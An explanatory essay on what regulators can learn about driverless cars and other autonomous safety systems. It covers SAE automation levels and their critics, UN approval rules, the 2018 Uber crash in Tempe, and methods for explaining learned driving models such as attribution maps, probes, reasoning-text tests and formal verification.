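# How Much Regulators Can Understand Autonomous Safety Systems

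## What automation levels tell a regulator and what they leave out

Autonomous safety systems are machines that carry out tasks on which lives depend, without constant human supervision. They include driverless cars, brakes that stop a car before its driver reacts, and systems in aircraft and hospitals. Regulators decide whether people may sell and use these machines, and they have to step in when one hurts somebody. For both jobs, they need some understanding of what a machine will do in a given situation, how often it will go wrong, and whether next month's software will behave like this month's. Driverless cars are the best documented case. Regulators have mostly described them using six automation levels, numbered 0 to 5, based on how the person and the machine divide the driving.

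A Waymo taxi in San Francisco can carry a passenger with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, is the largest operator of such cars in the United States, according to public policy lecturer Mark Fagan's *The Road Ahead for Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* in The Regulatory Review. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal authority responsible for the car's safety, while California decides, through a permit, whether Waymo may offer rides in it. NHTSA's binding standards cover the vehicle and its equipment but do not test how it drives. Fagan notes that the federal government has so far issued only voluntary guidelines on automated driving, which NHTSA is now revising. According to an October 2026 NHTSA paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rule-making, the agency opened a call for comments on 31 July 2026 and plans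 to keep it open for at least a year. Possible chapters cover topics ranging from work zones to crashworthiness.

Any official, journalist or passenger can already state the taxi's automation level. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, assumes the cars are Level 4 and asks what a Level 5 car would need.

### The driving task and the six levels

The levels come from J3016, a document that the engineers' association SAE International first issued in 2014. A reader needs a few terms to understand them. The *dynamic driving task* is what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, accelerating, braking, and watching and reacting to the road. It doesn't include choosing a destination or planning the route, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the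 makers designed the system for. Under new United Nations rules, a description of this domain has to cover geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) by the law firm Sidley Austin. *Fallback* is what has to happen when the system fails or the car leaves that domain, which is that either someone takes over the driving or the system brings the car to a safe stop.

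| Level | SAE's name | Who does the driving task | Who provides the fallback | Limited to a design domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Does not apply |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Person, while the system handles either steering or speed | Person | Yes |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | System steers and controls speed; person watches the road and supervises | Person | Yes |
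| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | Person, when the system asks | Yes |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System | Yes |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System | No |

SAE uses the term *automated driving system* (ADS) at Level 3 and above for the hardware and software that together do the whole driving task on a sustained basis. Fagan thinks Level 3 is the hardest level for policymakers because they have to decide when the person must step in and who is responsible for a crash. He would keep Level 3 operation to a minimum. No Level 5 car is in service anywhere.

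An automation level applies to the function in use, not to the car, so the same car may drive at Level 3 on a motorway and at Level 2 in a town. A level also describes the system's design. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current text of J3016, defines a role as the one the design assigns to a person or machine, however well or badly they perform it. In SAE's example, a driver who has switched on adaptive cruise control and stopped watching the road still has the role of driver, even though he is neglecting it.

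From the level, NHTSA knows that the taxi's makers designed it to drive, and to reach safety if something goes wrong, with no person standing by to take over. An investigator can use this to decide whom to ask about the seconds before a crash, and whether a passenger asleep on the back seat was doing anything wrong. The level does not settle who the law regards as the car's operator. According to the glossary *Automated Driving Roles*, Texas and Florida treat the engaged ADS as the operator for purposes of traffic law, whereas California, if the driver's seat is empty, treats whoever caused the technology to engage as the operator. The legal operator of a Level 4 car with no one in the driver's seat could therefore change on a trip from Los Angeles to Houston while its level stayed the same.

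### Approval before sale, or checks after it

How much weight an authority gives a label depends partly on when it examines the car. Under *type approval*, used in the European Union, an authority must test and approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Under *self-certification*, used in the United States, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the standards and the regulator, NHTSA, checks afterwards. An approval authority therefore has the opportunity and the duty to ask how an automated system works before the car goes on sale, while NHTSA tends to get that opportunity after something has gone wrong.

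There is more to the difference than timing. Federal law requires American vehicle standards to be specific and objective, as Sidley points out, and that suits a brake or a headlamp, where a laboratory can measure a stopping distance or a beam. Nobody has written such a standard for driving in traffic, so Waymo has no federal standard for automated driving to certify against. The EU has had type-approval rules for the ADS of fully automated vehicles since the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Some countries fit neither description neatly. Australia belongs to the UN agreement under which countries recognise each other's type approvals, yet it issues none itself, as its delegate reminded colleagues in the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). (UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, is where governments negotiate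 vehicle rules.)

A level does not count as evidence in either regime. An approval authority cannot approve a system knowing only that it is "Level 4", and a manufacturer that declares "Level 4" does not vouch for any particular degree of safety.

### Two Level 4 cars

Suppose two companies each want to put a Level 4 car into use. One makes a valet-parking system: the owner gets out at the entrance to a garage and the empty car drives off to find a space. In its 2026 amendment of the EU rules, the European Commission treats this as a separate use, in parking areas and at very low speed. The other company makes the San Francisco taxi. Both cars are Level 4 because they do the whole driving task and their own fallback within a design domain, but only the taxi has to turn left across oncoming traffic in the rain. A regulator who knows only the level knows that each car has a design domain, but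 not what conditions it includes.

The level also doesn't show how often a system fails. Two systems whose designers gave them the same role are at the same level, even if one drives a million kilometres between serious mistakes and the other drives a thousand. A higher level doesn't mean a safer car, since a Level 2 car with an attentive driver may well crash less than a poor Level 4 car.

The two cars may run on very different software. One company's engineers may have written explicit rules for who has right of way, and used trained models only to recognise pedestrians and signs. The other may have built an *end-to-end system*, in which a single model goes from sensor data to driving decisions. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned its UN partners that regulators have limited insight into how such systems make decisions, and that investigators may struggle to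 find the root cause of an accident. Investigating a crash could therefore be quite different for the two cars, even though both are Level 4.

The level also stays the same when a company updates its driving software, unless the update changes which tasks the human and the system each perform. Such an update can reach the whole fleet wirelessly overnight. The level doesn't show how often a fleet needs remote help either. In J3016, a remote assistant supplies information or advice while the ADS goes on driving, so a fleet that calls for help on every trip and one that hardly ever calls are both Level 4.

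### Systems that act for a moment

Automatic emergency braking acts on its own. When its software detects from radar or camera data that a collision is close, it brakes, often before the driver has noticed anything. Yet SAE International excludes it from the J3016 scale, along with lane keeping assistance and electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, because these systems intervene only momentarily and do not perform the driving task on a sustained basis. The driver is still driving before and after the intervention. J3016 also excludes systems that only warn the driver, since they do none of the driving.

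That reasoning is sound for a scale of who is driving, but it gives an odd result for anyone who wants a list of machines that take life-and-death action unsupervised. A car whose only assistance is an emergency brake is Level 0, "No Driving Automation", yet its software can stop it on a motorway. The car behind may run into it if it brakes for a shadow, and a driver who has come to rely on the system will brake too late if it misses a child. No driver can supervise an intervention that is over in a second, so during that second the system is as unsupervised as a driverless taxi. A regulator needs to find out the same things about both: what the sensors picked up, how often this happens, and whether the maker has changed the software since.

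The exclusion does not apply to cars with an ADS, because SAE counts crash avoidance as part of what an ADS does. The scale can therefore cover a hard stop in a car with an ADS but not the same stop, made by the same kind of software, in a car without one.

### The critics, and the case for a vocabulary

In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, accepts J3016 as a set of definitions but objects to its use in law. He writes that the industry promotes J3016 as the basis for safety regulation even though it is explicitly not a safety standard. He adds that companies exploit a "Level 2 loophole" to test autonomous vehicles on public roads without the oversight such tests would otherwise receive.

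The loophole exists because a level describes a design. Suppose a state requires a permit and crash reports for tests at Levels 3 to 5. A company has software that already steers, brakes and turns at junctions, and it hopes the software will one day drive alone. If the company declares that a driver must supervise at all times, the feature is Level 2 and the permit rules do not apply. The same software runs on the same streets, and the company relies on the owner to follow the manual's instruction to supervise. Koopman illustrates the danger with a video in which a car turns into oncoming traffic while its driver tests Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software, then in beta. He proposes that regulators stop using the level as the dividing line. Production automation similar to cruise control would stay under conventional oversight, while test platforms with a human driver on board would have to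 follow SAE J3018, a separate document on conducting such road tests safely.

Regulators do rely on J3016. NHTSA (2026) cited it, alongside a Texas statute, in a proposed rule in March. NHTSA's report to Congress, *Research and Rulemaking Activities on Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems*, defines its scope as Levels 3 to 5. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers systems that assist a driver who stays in charge, also refers to SAE's levels. None of these texts treats the levels as a measure of safety, but each uses the line between Levels 2 and 3 to define which cars it covers, which is enough to create the loophole.

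Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe raise a different objection in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020). They argue that the scale makes autonomy look like a property that a vehicle has more or less of, which hides how much the vehicle depends on its surroundings, such as roads, infrastructure, other road users and people working behind the scenes. The numbering also makes the levels look like a ladder with Level 5 at the top. The valet-parking car supports their argument, since it reaches Level 4 largely because somebody chose easy surroundings for it.

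SAE's side responds that the levels were only ever meant as a vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for J3016's tenth anniversary, describes how the document began by giving the field common terms and later expanded to cover human roles. In an interview for SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the J3016 committee's chair presented it as a way to characterise the technology in broad terms, like a constitution.

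"Level 3" is a more definite term than "self-driving," and SAE International is not to blame for badly drafted statutes that use its levels. But when a law makes a permit depend on a vehicle's level, the manufacturer has a reason to prefer one level to another, and it also chooses the level, because it decides what the design is. SAE is not entirely uninvolved in this legal use. When it announced the 2021 edition of J3016, the standard that defines the levels, it called the document the industry's most-cited reference on driving automation and pointed to its use in laws and regulations.

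That edition is now more than five years old. It introduced terms for remote assistance and remote driving, and the collective name "driver support systems" for Levels 1 and 2, according to Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation*. The International Organization for Standardization has marked its technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards institute. The agenda for a UN working group's meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, includes an item headed "SAE J3016-2026", so a new edition must be close, if it is not already out. NHTSA was still citing the 2021 text in March.

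### Other ways of sorting

Governments that had to write approval rules for automated driving have meanwhile tried a coarser scheme. UN Regulation No. 185, on approving automated driving systems, passed a vote in Geneva in June 2026, along with Global Technical Regulation No. 26, its counterpart for countries such as the United States, China and Canada. No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

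The regulation sorts ADS features into two classes, where J3016 has Levels 3, 4 and 5. FAME's *ADS feature* (2025), an entry in a European glossary, defines a feature as an application of an ADS for a specific use within an operational design domain. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who takes over at the system's request, while an ADSF-2 feature does not. The work started from a 2019 UN framework document, which by AUTOCRYPT's account was still about "SAE Level 3 and above".

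ADSF-1 corresponds roughly to Level 3, and ADSF-2 to Levels 4 and 5. However, SAE allows a fallback-ready user to be outside the vehicle, whereas the UN's fallback user must be inside it, as *Automated Driving Roles* sets out. A Level 3 lorry whose human backup sits in an office would therefore not qualify as ADSF-1, and it would have to manage its own fallback to qualify as ADSF-2. A regulator also cannot tell from the class who is on board. SAE's April 2026 proposal, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, asked for the text to make clear that a vehicle with an ADSF-2 feature may still have human users, and that features of both classes must aim to stop in a safe place, within the traffic rules, after leaving their domain.

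Even this single dividing line depends on a definition of when a person is ready to take over. The adopted text requires the fallback user to sit correctly, to be able to drive, and to be touching the steering control before the system gives up control. A car can easily detect a hand on the wheel, but that is poor evidence that the person is paying attention. In papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs for an October 2026 meeting, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed replacing the touch requirement with one that the person be in a physical position to operate the controls. They also proposed letting the person's gaze move between several areas relevant to driving instead of resting on one.

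An ADSF class carries less information than a level does. The drafters accepted this because they did not intend to rely much on labels. They relied more on audited safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as the co-chair of the drafting group told delegates in March 2026. China still uses numbered levels. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported in August that the country had released a mandatory national safety standard for these systems. The standard, GB 44721-2026, applies to Levels 3 and 4.

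In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out a scale based on authority, meaning who may decide and who may overrule. At Level 1, the AI assists a person, who keeps full authority. At Level 2, teaming, the system may decide and act while a person directs or supervises it. At Level 3, advanced automation, the person can at most step in when alerted, and in the extreme case cannot step in at all. Unlike J3016, a scale of this kind can record the action of the emergency brake, which takes authority from the driver for one second and then returns it. EASA's levels apply only to systems that contain AI, so an inspector learns a little about how a system was made from the fact that it has a level, but nothing about how reliable it is. There is no agreed scale of either kind for general-purpose AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on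 a user's behalf.

### Four questions about one taxi

Suppose the taxi in San Francisco has pulled out in front of a motorcyclist. NHTSA's investigator knows from the car's Level 4 classification that nobody was supposed to be driving, but not why the car acted as it did. If its behaviour came from training rather than from rules somebody wrote, the engineers who built it may be unable to tell her. She also needs to know how often the system fails, which she can't infer from a single crash. She could learn either the cause or the failure rate without learning the other. The company will argue that the car is safe enough for the streets it works on, and someone at the agency has to judge whether that argument is sound. All of this takes months, during which the company keeps improving its software, so the investigator's findings may no longer apply to the system in use by the time she has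 them.

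## Why a learned driving system is hard to explain

How much NHTSA's investigator can learn about the taxi and the motorcyclist depends on how the company built its software. If engineers split the driving into stages, she can examine each stage's results. If they trained a single model to do all of it, she can see the model's inputs and outputs but has to infer the rest.

### Driving in stages, or all at once

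A *modular* system passes results from one program to the next. Perception software uses data from the cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to list objects with their types, positions and speeds. It also works out where the car is, often by matching the sensor data against a detailed map. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning software chooses a path and speed that keep clear of those predicted positions and comply with traffic law. Control software turns the path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

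An outsider can compare each stage's output with a video of the scene. She can see, for example, that the perception software listed a cyclist at a certain spot, the prediction software expected him to keep straight on, and the planner left him a metre of room. If the car hits him, she can look for the first stage that got something wrong. She can also read the rules for any stage that engineers wrote as explicit rules, but they rarely write the whole system that way. *A Blueprint for Improving Automated Driving System Safety* (D'Agostino, Michael and colleagues, 2024) describes systems that mix hand-written rules and maps with neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units whose settings come from training. Perception in particular relies on neural networks, so she may learn that the software mistook a cyclist for a bush without learning why.

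An end-to-end system has none of these hand-overs. In the simplest kind, developers use recordings of human driving to adjust the numbers inside one large network until the path it produces from the sensor data is close to the one the human took. Nobody programs the network to make a list of objects. An outsider can inspect the sensor recordings, the planned path and the car's movements, but no engineer assigned meanings to the layers of numbers in between. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), a study of the inner workings of such models, describes end-to-end training as drastically more opaque than the older combination of learned perception and rule-based planning.

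Many designs fall in between. Developers can train a network as a whole and still have it output the objects it has detected, so engineers can view them on a screen. This helps, but the car's path may also depend on information that isn't displayed, so showing a cyclist correctly on the screen does not prove that the car took the cyclist into account.

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The best public example of what an outsider can learn from a modular system comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not regulate. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted for testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber gave the investigators the trip data and, at their request, a playback of the sensor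 recordings, and they built a timeline from these.

| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave the woman | Path it predicted for her | What the system or operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None; not in the SUV's path | Kept going at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary | Kept going |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Kept going |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Kept going |
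| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the left lane | Kept going |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Kept going |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Kept going |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Found the plan no longer possible; held back braking for one second |
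| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane | Sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Not reported | Not reported | Operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the problem was how the software used the detections. It predicted an object's path by combining a typical goal for that kind of object with the object's previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the object's label changed. It assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, while it gave an unknown object no goal and treated it as stationary. So each time the woman's label changed, the software treated her as a new, stationary object, and when a label lasted, it treated her as something travelling along the neighbouring lane. It never predicted that she would cross. Even the right label might not have been enough immediately,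 because the software gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal and could predict that they would cross only after tracking them consistently as pedestrians.

Once the pedestrian was in the SUV's path, the software suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. Uber's engineers added this delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. They relied on the operator to step in, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, if the hardest braking the engineers allowed could no longer prevent the crash, the software did not brake that hard just to make the impact less severe.

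Each of these rules had a reason, and the NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre may be technically reasonable. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. An official who had read the rules one by one before the crash might well have approved them all. The modular design made the crash easy to explain afterwards, and Uber could act on the explanation. The company made four changes to the software, each corresponding to something in the timeline: the software kept an object's history when its label changed, could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, no longer held back braking in emergencies, and would brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

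The timeline does not explain why the lidar software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. The NTSB treated misclassification as an expected limitation of any such system, one that Uber should have managed with further layers of protection. It attributed the probable cause to the operator rather than the software, because she was looking at her phone and failed to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor handling of safety risks as a contributing factor.

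### The same crash with an end-to-end system

Suppose the SUV had run on a single model. The investigators would still have its speed, the brake commands, the video of the operator and, if the company had kept the raw data, the radar and lidar readings from 5.6 seconds before impact. They would have the path the model produced at each moment, and could see that it led straight on until the last second or two. They could also see the hold on braking if engineers had written it as a separate rule around the model.

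For a learned system, the middle two columns of the table would be missing, because it would have no labels and no predicted path for the woman. It would also have no line of code that discards her history. The model might never have had this fault, since it would have had no labels to switch between. But it might have had a similar weakness, such as a poor memory for objects that look ambiguous, and nobody could have found that by searching the code for a rule.

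Investigators could still experiment by replaying the recording without the bicycle, or with the woman on a crosswalk, to see whether the planned path changed. They might discover that the model brakes for people on foot but not for people pushing bicycles. That would identify a cause, and be enough to warn other operators, without explaining the model's inner workings. Such experiments require the exact version of the model that was driving and a replay that gives the same result when repeated. Some driving models use random numbers to generate a path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) compared original scenes with altered ones in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They had to match the random seeds, the starting values for those numbers, so that chance would not account for the difference.

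In a paper on end-to-end systems that it took to a UN working group in Sydney in October 2026, Japan lists limited insight into decisions, the difficulty of finding root causes, and reproducibility as concerns, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan also says that such systems can respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. It proposes that countries first identify the key issues, then discuss and organise them, including possible requirements for end-to-end systems alone, and only then consider amending the rules. The proposal doesn't include a test that a manufacturer could pass or fail.

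### Why the code and the weights do not help

Suppose the company gave the investigator everything, leaving aside whether she has the power to demand it. In Uber's system, a programmer could have found the instruction that cleared an object's history. The code of a neural network is much less informative, because it is short and looks nearly the same whatever the network has learned to do. A typical unit takes numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it and computes

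output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where training has set the weights, w₁ to wₙ, and the constant b. Anyone can check the arithmetic. But a weight of 0.37 means nothing on its own, because its effect depends on what the earlier units respond to and on what later units do with the result, and therefore on all the other weights.

The max(0, …) in the formula makes the system harder to explain because each unit can be either on, passing a signal forward, or off, passing on zero. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations of on and off, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and each combination can treat the network's inputs differently. Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that the chipmaker NVIDIA has released, has about 10 billion weights.

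According to the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), an algorithm's code may not contain enough information for a trained observer, or even its designer, to explain its decisions. Researchers have therefore developed methods that summarise what a neural network is doing, and have begun to test whether the summaries are accurate.

### Attribution maps

An attribution map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most affected an output, such as the planned path. One common method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a neutral image, often a black one, and blends in the real image in small steps. At each step it calculates how much a slight change in each pixel would change the output. For each pixel, it then averages these results and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and neutral values.

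*TuringPAI* (2026) applies this method to two versions of a driving model, using seven camera views of one left turn by day and another by night. In the daytime scene, the maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist on the right and a pedestrian near the crossing. This would reassure an investigator, since a careful driver would look in the same places. But the paper presents the maps as a qualitative comparison, and a map that matches our idea of good driving may still misrepresent the model.

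Medical imaging has a longer record of testing whether maps that rank pixels by importance explain a model's output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reviews the earlier work. In one set of experiments, some mapping methods were insensitive to the model's own parameters, so their maps could hardly have explained what the model had learned. In another, researchers deleted the pixels that the maps ranked highest and retrained the model, and several methods did little better than a random ranking. However, filling the deleted areas with a fixed colour can distort the result of this test. Other researchers changed images too slightly for a person to notice and got different maps.

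Even an accurate map shows only where the important pixels are. ITF reproduces an example in which nearly the same part of an image is highlighted for two entirely different conclusions. In Tempe, a map might have highlighted the woman three seconds before impact while the SUV drove on. An investigator would have learned that she influenced the SUV's path, but not that the software took her for something travelling along the next lane. *Driving the Wrong Way* adds that several factors usually influence a driving decision at once, but these maps show only the most prominent.

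Attribution maps may have a more modest use. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) computes maps for three end-to-end planners and investigates whether they can indicate that a planned path is risky. If they can do so reliably, a regulator could use them as a warning even without knowing what has gone wrong in the planner.

### Probes of internal representations

A *probe* is a small, separate program that researchers train to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. They might run a driving model on thousands of scenes, record the numbers in one of its layers, and train the probe to tell from those numbers alone whether a pedestrian is about to cross. If the probe succeeds on new scenes, the information is present in that layer.

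A probe may find information that the driving model does not use, just as a person can notice the colour of a passing car without driving any differently. To test whether the information affects the car's path, researchers have to change the model's internal numbers so that "about to cross" becomes "standing still" and see whether the path changes too. In the Tempe case, a successful probe would rule out the explanation that the model had no information about the crossing, but it would not explain why the car did not brake.

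Research into the concepts inside driving models is very new, though similar research on general-purpose language models is further along. *Driving the Wrong Way*, from July 2026, tries to separate the concepts behind a driving decision inside an end-to-end model. The paper presents its method as the only known concept-based one for looking inside such models. A regulator who accepted a manufacturer's probe results today would have almost no independent research to compare them with.

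### Models that give reasons

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and produce both a path and a text, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk". If every car logged these texts, investigators could easily read them. *ORION* (2025), which introduced one of these models, pointed to scenes in which the text, the decision and the path were consistent, and described the method's "surprising interpretability". Even in those scenes, the text may have had nothing to do with the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that the text may explain an action after the fact.

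Manalu and colleagues tested this by editing the reasons that four models had generated and having each model produce a path from the edited version. Some edits reversed the decision, for example from nudging left around a truck to nudging right. Others deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. As a control, the researchers reworded the reasons without changing their meaning and subtracted any effect this had on the path. They then compared the remaining shift in the path with the shift caused by blanking the cameras.

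For the models ORION and AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler shifted the path by about 16 per cent as much as blanking the cameras. Changing the text's meaning shifted it by only about 3 per cent as much. Their paths depended on some text being present, but little on its meaning. Alpamayo 1.5 responded more to meaning, with shifts of 14 to 19 per cent.

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described the path correctly. When AutoVLA's text said left or right, the path went that way in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The comparison may understate Alpamayo's accuracy, because its stated manoeuvres include small nudges around obstacles. The researchers judged direction by the side on which the path ended, and on a bending road that could depend more on the bend than on the nudge.

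In the two tests, AutoVLA's text was usually right about where the car would go, but changing the text's meaning hardly affected the path. The text and the path probably both come from the same processing of the images. If so, a log of the text would describe ordinary driving fairly well but could be wrong about the unusual scene that led to a crash. Alpamayo's text influenced the path more but was a less accurate guide to it. In another experiment, the researchers erased from the images the object that a model's text had given as the reason for its manoeuvre. Encouragingly, the models' text stopped mentioning the object, but in some cases the new text called for a different manoeuvre while the path stayed about the same.

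Another research group reached a similar ranking. *VLADriveBench* (2026) tested ORION and two Alpamayo models in a driving simulator. According to *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), it found that Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning shapes its actions, whereas ORION's is a by-product. NVIDIA had trained Alpamayo 1.5 specifically to make its reasoning and actions consistent, so such training may help. The size of the effect is less certain because the Alpamayo models were trained on real roads. *VLADriveBench* cautions that the simulator's unfamiliar images probably weakened the models' vision and made the reasoning text look more influential than it would be on a real street.

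A model's written explanation can also be poor because the model misjudges what matters in a scene. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car approaching a green light with a pedestrian by the crosswalk and a parked vehicle at the roadside. The car proceeds because the light is green. The pedestrian would become a reason to stop if they stepped out, and the parked vehicle is irrelevant. The paper tests 13 models on 7,285 questions of this kind, most of them yes-or-no. The best model answered 70.6 per cent correctly, where guessing would give roughly 46 per cent, and four models did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not produce more accurate paths. An approval authority therefore cannot treat a model's good answers about road scenes as evidence that it drives well.

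All these are research models, and the software in a commercial taxi may do better or worse. Researchers are also trying to tie a model's stated reasons more closely to its actions. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) starts from a rule-based planner, which records the constraints and safety checks that led it to choose a path. It turns this record into text and trains a driving model on the text and the path together. The reasons in the training data are true of the planner, but the trained model is a different system, so somebody would still have to edit its reasons and see whether the path changes, as Manalu and colleagues did. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes checking whether the text and the path agree while the car is driving. This check could catch the contradictions in Alpamayo's output, but not a text that agrees with the path and gives the wrong reason for it.

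*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* notes that writing out reasons takes too long for real-time driving. Some developers therefore train models to do the equivalent work in their internal numbers, which may leave no text to read. An investigator would then have to rely on probes again.

### What mathematics can prove

Formal verification tries to prove that a network can never make a certain kind of mistake, rather than explain its decisions. The historical case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks as a compact replacement. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published *Reluplex*, a method for proving statements about such networks.

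Each ACAS Xu network had 300 hidden units and took five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both. It used these to score five possible pieces of advice: do nothing, or turn weakly or strongly to the left or right. One statement to prove was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. "Near" and "from the left" are ranges of the input numbers, so the statement covers infinitely many situations, and testing cannot check them all.

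Katz and colleagues had a computer search for a counterexample, an input within those ranges for which the network gives different advice. Once each unit is fixed as on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, and standard methods can solve the problem quickly. There are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to try them all. *Reluplex* avoids most of them by postponing the choice for each unit until the search requires it. If the search ends without a counterexample, the statement holds for every input in those ranges. The researchers proved several statements and found inputs that violated others, but some searches ran out of time. They also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that the time needed by any known method can grow exponentially with the number of units in the worst case.

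Newer tools can handle far larger networks. They calculate guaranteed limits on what each layer can output and split the problem up where those limits are too loose. For image classifiers with millions of weights, they can often prove that changing a given image's pixels by less than a set amount won't alter its label. In 2022, the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, included a classifier with about 138 million weights, but the tools could only manage questions about changes to a few pixels. Alpamayo 1.5 is about 70 times as large as that classifier. Engineers can also verify small controllers with a handful of inputs, together with the equations for the vehicle's motion.

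Another obstacle, perhaps a bigger one than size, is stating what to prove. The inputs to ACAS Xu already had a meaning, so "approaching from the left" was easy to write down. The inputs to an end-to-end driving model are pixels. Nobody can specify the set of all images that show a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road, so nobody can state the theorem that would have mattered in Tempe. Proving that slight noise in one picture of her doesn't change the model's output is useful, but a regulator wants to know how the model will respond to the next person with a bicycle. A modular system is easier to verify in this respect, because engineers can write statements about its list of objects and prove them for the planner. However, the proof depends on the list being correct, and in Tempe the list was wrong.

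### Maps, fleets and people at a distance

A complete explanation of the model would not fully account for how a car behaves, because its behaviour can also depend on a map. Uber's software could drive only on routes the company had mapped in advance, and it used the mapped route as its initial motion plan. The map recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals and signs. A wrong or outdated map can therefore change how a car drives even if the weights in its networks stay the same.

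The way a company runs its fleet also matters, and someone who studied only the driving software would miss it. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had switched it off during tests because its radar might interfere with the test system's radar. When Thatcham Research, a British centre, recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

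An October 2026 United Kingdom paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs sorts the work that office staff do for a driverless fleet into four categories. *Remote termination* disables the automated driving features until someone lifts the order. *Remote fleet management* means observing the vehicles without doing any of the driving. *Remote assistance* is defined much as in J3016, and the ADS is still driving. *Remote driving* means that a person at a distance performs the driving task.

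International rules have been slow to make these distinctions. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft UN text used the word "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination. It also used both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposed clarification in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the drafters did not mean these to differ. EU law is clearer about who drives. DGITM (2024), a department of the French transport ministry, quotes it as saying that a remote intervention operator "shall not drive" the vehicle and that the ADS continues to perform the driving task.

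That rule determines who is driving, but not who caused a given movement. Suppose the San Francisco taxi had stopped at a blocked junction and asked for help, and a remote assistant had told it that the lane to the left was clear. The taxi pulled out and met the motorcyclist. The ADS was driving throughout, yet no attribution map or probe would lead the investigator to the assistant's mistake. She would need the message, the time it arrived and the images on the assistant's screen. Help may also fail to arrive. The United Kingdom suggests that countries might develop requirements for how an ADS should perform when the remote support it expects is missing.

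### Explanation or accountability

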